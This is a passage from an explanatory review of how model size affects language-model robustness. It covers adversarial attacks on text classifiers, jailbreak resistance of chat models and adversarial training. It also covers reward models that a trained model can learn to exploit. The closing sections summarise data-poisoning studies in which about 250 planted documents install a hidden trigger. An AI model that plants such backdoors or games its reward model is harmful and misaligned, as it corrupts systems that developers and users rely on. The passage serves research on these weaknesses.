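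That last result shows that a remedy can also work on a larger model, but not that larger models generalize more broadly from their training. Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey isolates the effect of size, which would require giving models of several sizes the same alignment training and comparing them on unfamiliar cases.

What a model learned earlier affects how it generalises from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models were trained on different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then went through identical alignment training. They generalised to different values, so the alignment examples alone can't have determined what the models learned from them.

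## What larger size does for language models

Larger language models are generally more accurate, but they are not reliably harder to fool. Larger size has made models much more robust on some tasks, but on others it has made no difference or made them more fragile. The benefit is more consistent when developers also train the models to resist the specific kind of failure.

### Text classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

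In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested openly available models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, whether an email is spam, or whether the first word of a text is longer than the second. They then attacked the models by altering texts in ways that left the correct answers unchanged. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes were not counted as vulnerability to attack.

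The Pythia results differed sharply from task to task:

| Task | Accuracy on unaltered text, smallest model | Largest model | How attack success changed with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.1% | 95.5% | Fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | Higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
| Word length | 87.6% | 96.0% | No clear change |

The attacks were stronger on some tasks than on others, so we can compare model sizes within a task but not across tasks. The word-length result is the most informative because the largest model was clearly better at the task but no more resistant to attack.

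Size made less difference among the Qwen2.5 models, partly because they cover a narrower range of sizes. It seemed to help on film reviews and on judging which of two replies is less harmful, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that the huge Qwen2.5 training set, much of it written by larger models, also narrowed the differences.

These experiments bear on the overfitting argument because a language model can most easily memorise its data during fine-tuning. Recording 20,000 two-way labels takes only 20,000 bits, and at 3.6 bits per parameter even the smallest Pythia model could store about 27 million bits. The largest has roughly 1,500 times as many parameters. If spare capacity were the main cause of fragility, the largest model should have been the easiest to fool on every task, but on film reviews it was among the hardest. The idea that models are fragile because they are too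 small can't explain the results on spam and word length.

In a further test, Howe and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5 chat models could be made to answer harmful requests they had at first refused. Resistance improved with every increase in model size. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones resisted better because they learned more from it.

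### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues tested whether larger models do learn more from adversarial training by training the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

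Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, but more computing power in total. The computing power needed for a round is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so if a model ten times larger needs half as many rounds, its adversarial training takes five times as much. Its original training on the same text takes ten times as much, so adversarial training accounts for about half as large a share of the total. Howe and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with the finding in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that this share shrinks as models grow.

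Models that started out more robust kept their lead through adversarial training but did not extend it. Size had a clearer benefit when the attack changed slightly after training. Large models kept most of their new robustness against the changed attack, whereas small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model's robustness carried over reliably to a very different attack, much as alignment training on familiar dilemmas failed to carry over to unfamiliar ones.

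Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when attackers and defenders both get more computing power. They measured how much an attacker must spend on each text to keep succeeding 2% of the time, and how that amount grows as the defender spends more on adversarial training. Over the range they tested, the relation was roughly

attacker's cost ∝ (defender's cost)ˢ, with s < 1

If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The exponent was below 1 at every model size, so attackers kept the advantage. That advantage shrank as the models grew because, for the same amount of defence compute, a larger model took more compute to attack. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. But nobody has tested this beyond about 12 billion parameters, and in image classifiers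 the gains from scaling up adversarial training came slowly.

### Models that score and retrieve text

A *reward model* scores another language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that model. Mistakes in the scores matter because the model in training can learn to exploit them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested three reward models from one series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They took 100 questions on which all three models scored the good answer above three bad ones, then altered the bad answers and counted how often one outscored the good answer. In a separate test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into good answers and counted how often the score went up.

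| Parameters | Bad answers that won after simple edits | Irrelevant insertions that raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 2.01% |

The middle model, with 3 billion parameters, also did best against two more sophisticated kinds of edit. The comparison includes only one model at each size, so something particular to this model may explain its lead, and the figures aren't evidence that medium-sized models are best. They do show that going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters doesn't necessarily add any protection.

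Training made a larger difference. Tamber and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and simple edits succeeded against it 93.3% of the time. Strong adversarial training against such edits reduced this to 29.7%. The measured success rate also depends on how long testers search for harmful edits. Against an adversarially trained model that retrieves passages for a search engine, a short search succeeded 9% of the time and a longer one 78%. A weak test could easily make one size of model look safe when it isn't.

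Larger size appears more helpful in retrieval models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that attack success on one collection of questions fell from 25.1% to 11.0% as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. On another collection, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 8-billion one. Larger models also handled ordinary changes to the query better, but the gain was more consistent for surface changes to the wording than for reordered or paraphrased queries.

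### Rewording, faulty reasoning and wrong examples

Rewording test questions can show how stable a language model is without an adversarial attack. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replaced words with synonyms in standard test questions and gave both versions to 23 models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Changing the sentence structure while keeping the words lowered it by only 1.6 points.

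Larger models tended to lose more points on MMLU, but this is weak evidence that size makes them fragile, because most of the pattern disappears once we allow for guessing. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and a model that starts near that score has few points to lose. The last column below divides the points each model lost by the points it originally had above 25%.

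| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost | Share of accuracy above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.7% | 0.9 | Nothing to lose |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |

A version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the synonyms, which may have favoured that model. But the same calculation gives 24% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 16% for the one with 235 billion. For Gemma 3, it gives about 18% at both 4 billion and 27 billion. By this measure, larger models were somewhat more stable or no different.

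Some synonyms can also make a question harder. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which removes the term that a well-read person would look for. Some models may also have been trained on the original questions. In that case, part of the drop reflects an inflated original score, which is overfitting only in the sense of benchmark tuning.

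The effect of size also depends on the kind of disturbance. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) placed faults in a model's written reasoning and measured the effect on its final answers. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the robustness score rose by 0.194 when the fault was an arithmetic error, but by only 0.006 when it was a superfluous step. Small models already coped well with superfluous steps, so larger ones had little room to improve. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) fed models text split into tokens in unusual ways. On mathematical problems, this reduced accuracy by 14.65% at 4 billion parameters and by 10.84% at 14 billion. Most of the overall gains from size came before 8 billion.

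*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 models on a task they had to learn from a few examples in the prompt, some wrongly labelled. Larger models generally tolerated more wrong labels, although a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 7-billion one. Models that could not do the task well with correct examples tolerated almost no wrong labels. Because their parameters do not change during this task, the models cannot overfit to the wrong labels in the usual sense and can only give them too much weight when answering.

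Larger models also do worse than smaller ones on some ordinary questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports this for 7.7% of benchmark problems. A developer therefore can't assume that switching to a larger model will fix every failure without creating new ones.

### Whether larger models fail less predictably

A model may give the same wrong answer every time, or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They put the same task to one model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

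error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and an incoherence of 1 means all its error comes from variance.

Imagine a model that writes a program many times, with ten automatic tests for each version. A passed test counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, and the target is 1 on every test. Averaged over the ten tests, three patterns of failure give these values:

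| Pattern | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same one of the ten tests | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails each test in one run out of ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Fails each test in eight runs out of ten | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

A model that fails one test in ten can therefore have an incoherence of 0 if its failures repeat, or 0.9 if they don't. The model in the last row writes much worse programs than the one above it, but it counts as more coherent because it fails so consistently.

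Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a model did or the number of actions it took, across multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, but difficulty didn't fully explain the effect. Among several attempts at the same question, the longer ones were less consistent with one another, although about equally accurate.

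Size had no consistent effect on how coherent models' errors were. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so incoherence rose even though total error fell.

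Averaging several answers is one way to reduce variance. In an experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, averaging nine answers reduces variance to 0.01, which cuts the error from 0.10 to 0.02 and the incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. This works for questions, but an AI agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

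The paper's conclusions about size drew sharp criticism. Critics pointed out that incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most comparisons, whereas the abstract stressed the cases in which it rose. They added that incoherence is a ratio and so cannot measure how dangerous a model is. A model that hardly ever fails may have an incoherence close to 1, while a broken one that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0. They also argued that the artificial task reveals nothing about a future system with harmful goals, because the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than from pursuing a different goal.

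Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that two of the three main comparisons did show incoherence rising with intelligence. But one was the artificial task and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by impression, so neither measured a language model at ordinary work. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that the ratio is meant to describe the kind of failure, not its frequency, and that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. Hägele and colleagues did revise their blog post, and now describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error incoherence. The critics were more convincing on the effect of size. Their objections leave the finding about length largely intact, though it is less surprising than the paper's title suggests.

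Agents that carry out whole tasks show a similar gap between ability and consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models and found that gains in ability over about two years had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It equals 1 if a model always fails or always succeeds, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that used to fail every attempt at a task therefore scores as less consistent when it starts to succeed at some of them.

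### Why this variance does not measure overfitting

Hägele and colleagues use an equation that looks the same as the textbook bias–variance decomposition, but their variance has a different source. Textbook variance comes from training on different samples of data, and it is high in overfitted models because each has fitted the chance features of its own sample. Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model and vary only the random sampling of its output and, in some tests, the worked examples in the prompt.

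The two measures can even give opposite results. Suppose a model has memorised a misprint from a web page that says a bridge opened in 1932, when the true year is 1923. It answers "1932" every time, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. A second model, trained without that page, gives the right year. In the textbook decomposition, part of the first model's error is therefore variance, because the answer depends on which pages were in the training data.

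A developer can also reduce the scatter in a model's outputs by making it choose the most likely next token every time. This leaves every parameter unchanged, along with anything the model has memorised. A language model's level of incoherence is therefore no evidence of whether it is overfitted. Measuring a large model's textbook variance would require training it repeatedly on different data, which is rarely affordable at the largest sizes.

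### Planted documents and memorised exceptions

Experiments on *data poisoning*, in which someone plants harmful documents in a model's training data, address the question of memorised exceptions more directly. The largest such study to date is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents taught a model to produce nonsense in one particular context and behave normally everywhere else.

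An attacker needed about the same number of planted documents at every model size, not a fixed share of the training data as many people had assumed, so training on more text did not make larger models harder to poison. A hundred documents were not enough at any size, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training data.

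These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, far too many to memorise in full, but they still learned a very rare exception. A network can therefore acquire an unstable region without closely fitting all its training data, if the data contain a consistent pattern often enough for the network to learn it.

Clean text didn't dilute the effect, probably because almost none of it contradicted the planted documents. When wrong labels are scattered among correct ones, by contrast, the correct labels on similar examples outnumber them and can offset their effect.

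The resulting region was also narrow. In a related experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, contexts that closely resembled the planted one did not trigger the unwanted behaviour, and performance elsewhere was unaffected. This is perhaps the closest thing in language models to the spike on the graph paper. But "overfitting" is not quite the right word for it, because the models also showed the behaviour on texts they had not trained on. They had learned a general rule that someone had deliberately put in the data.

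Further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour. Anthropic cautions that nobody yet knows whether the near-constant number holds for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The largest model in the study is also small by the standards of late 2026.

Size may make planted material easier to remove. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) held the share of planted text fixed and measured how far it shifted a model's preferences between pairs of named things. The shift was about the same at all sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers then trained the models to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing a chatbot. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift, while the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept under 15%. As with Howe and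 colleagues' classifiers, the later training helped larger models more.

Random errors differ because they contain no pattern to learn. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) corrupted a random share of the training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text than matched models trained without corruption. When each model was trained on the amount of data recommended for its size, the larger ones were more sensitive to corruption. This result most favours the view that bigger language models suffer more from noise. However, the damage was to average performance on ordinary text. It also changed during training, so size alone doesn't determine it.
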